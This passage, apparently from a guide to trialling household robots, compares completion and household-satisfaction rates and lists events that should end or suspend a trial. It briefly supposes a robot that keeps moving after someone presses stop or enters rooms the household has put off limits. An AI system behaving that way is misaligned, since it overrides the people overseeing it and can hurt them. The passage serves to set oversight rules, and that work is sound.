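Only 52% of the tasks were both finished and welcome, although the company could report a completion rate of 70% and the household would be content with a similar share, 72%. The nine tasks that the robot finished but the household wasn't content with are the best place to look for missing instructions, and the closed book would be among them. In the ten unfinished but acceptable cases, the robot may have left a drawing on the floor because it wasn't sure, and counting those cases as failures would teach it to guess.

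Some events should end the trial, or at least suspend it until somebody has found and fixed the cause:

- The robot injures a person or an animal, or keeps moving after someone presses stop.
- It enters a room or handles an object that the household has put off limits.
- An operator looks or takes over without permission.
- It repeats a mistake that someone has corrected twice.
- Any member of the household wants it to stop, including those who never give it instructions.

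Less serious trouble, such as a broken plate, can send the robot back one stage. A major software update should do the same, because a company can replace the robot's control model overnight, and the family that approved the old model has never seen the new one handle breakable things in their home.
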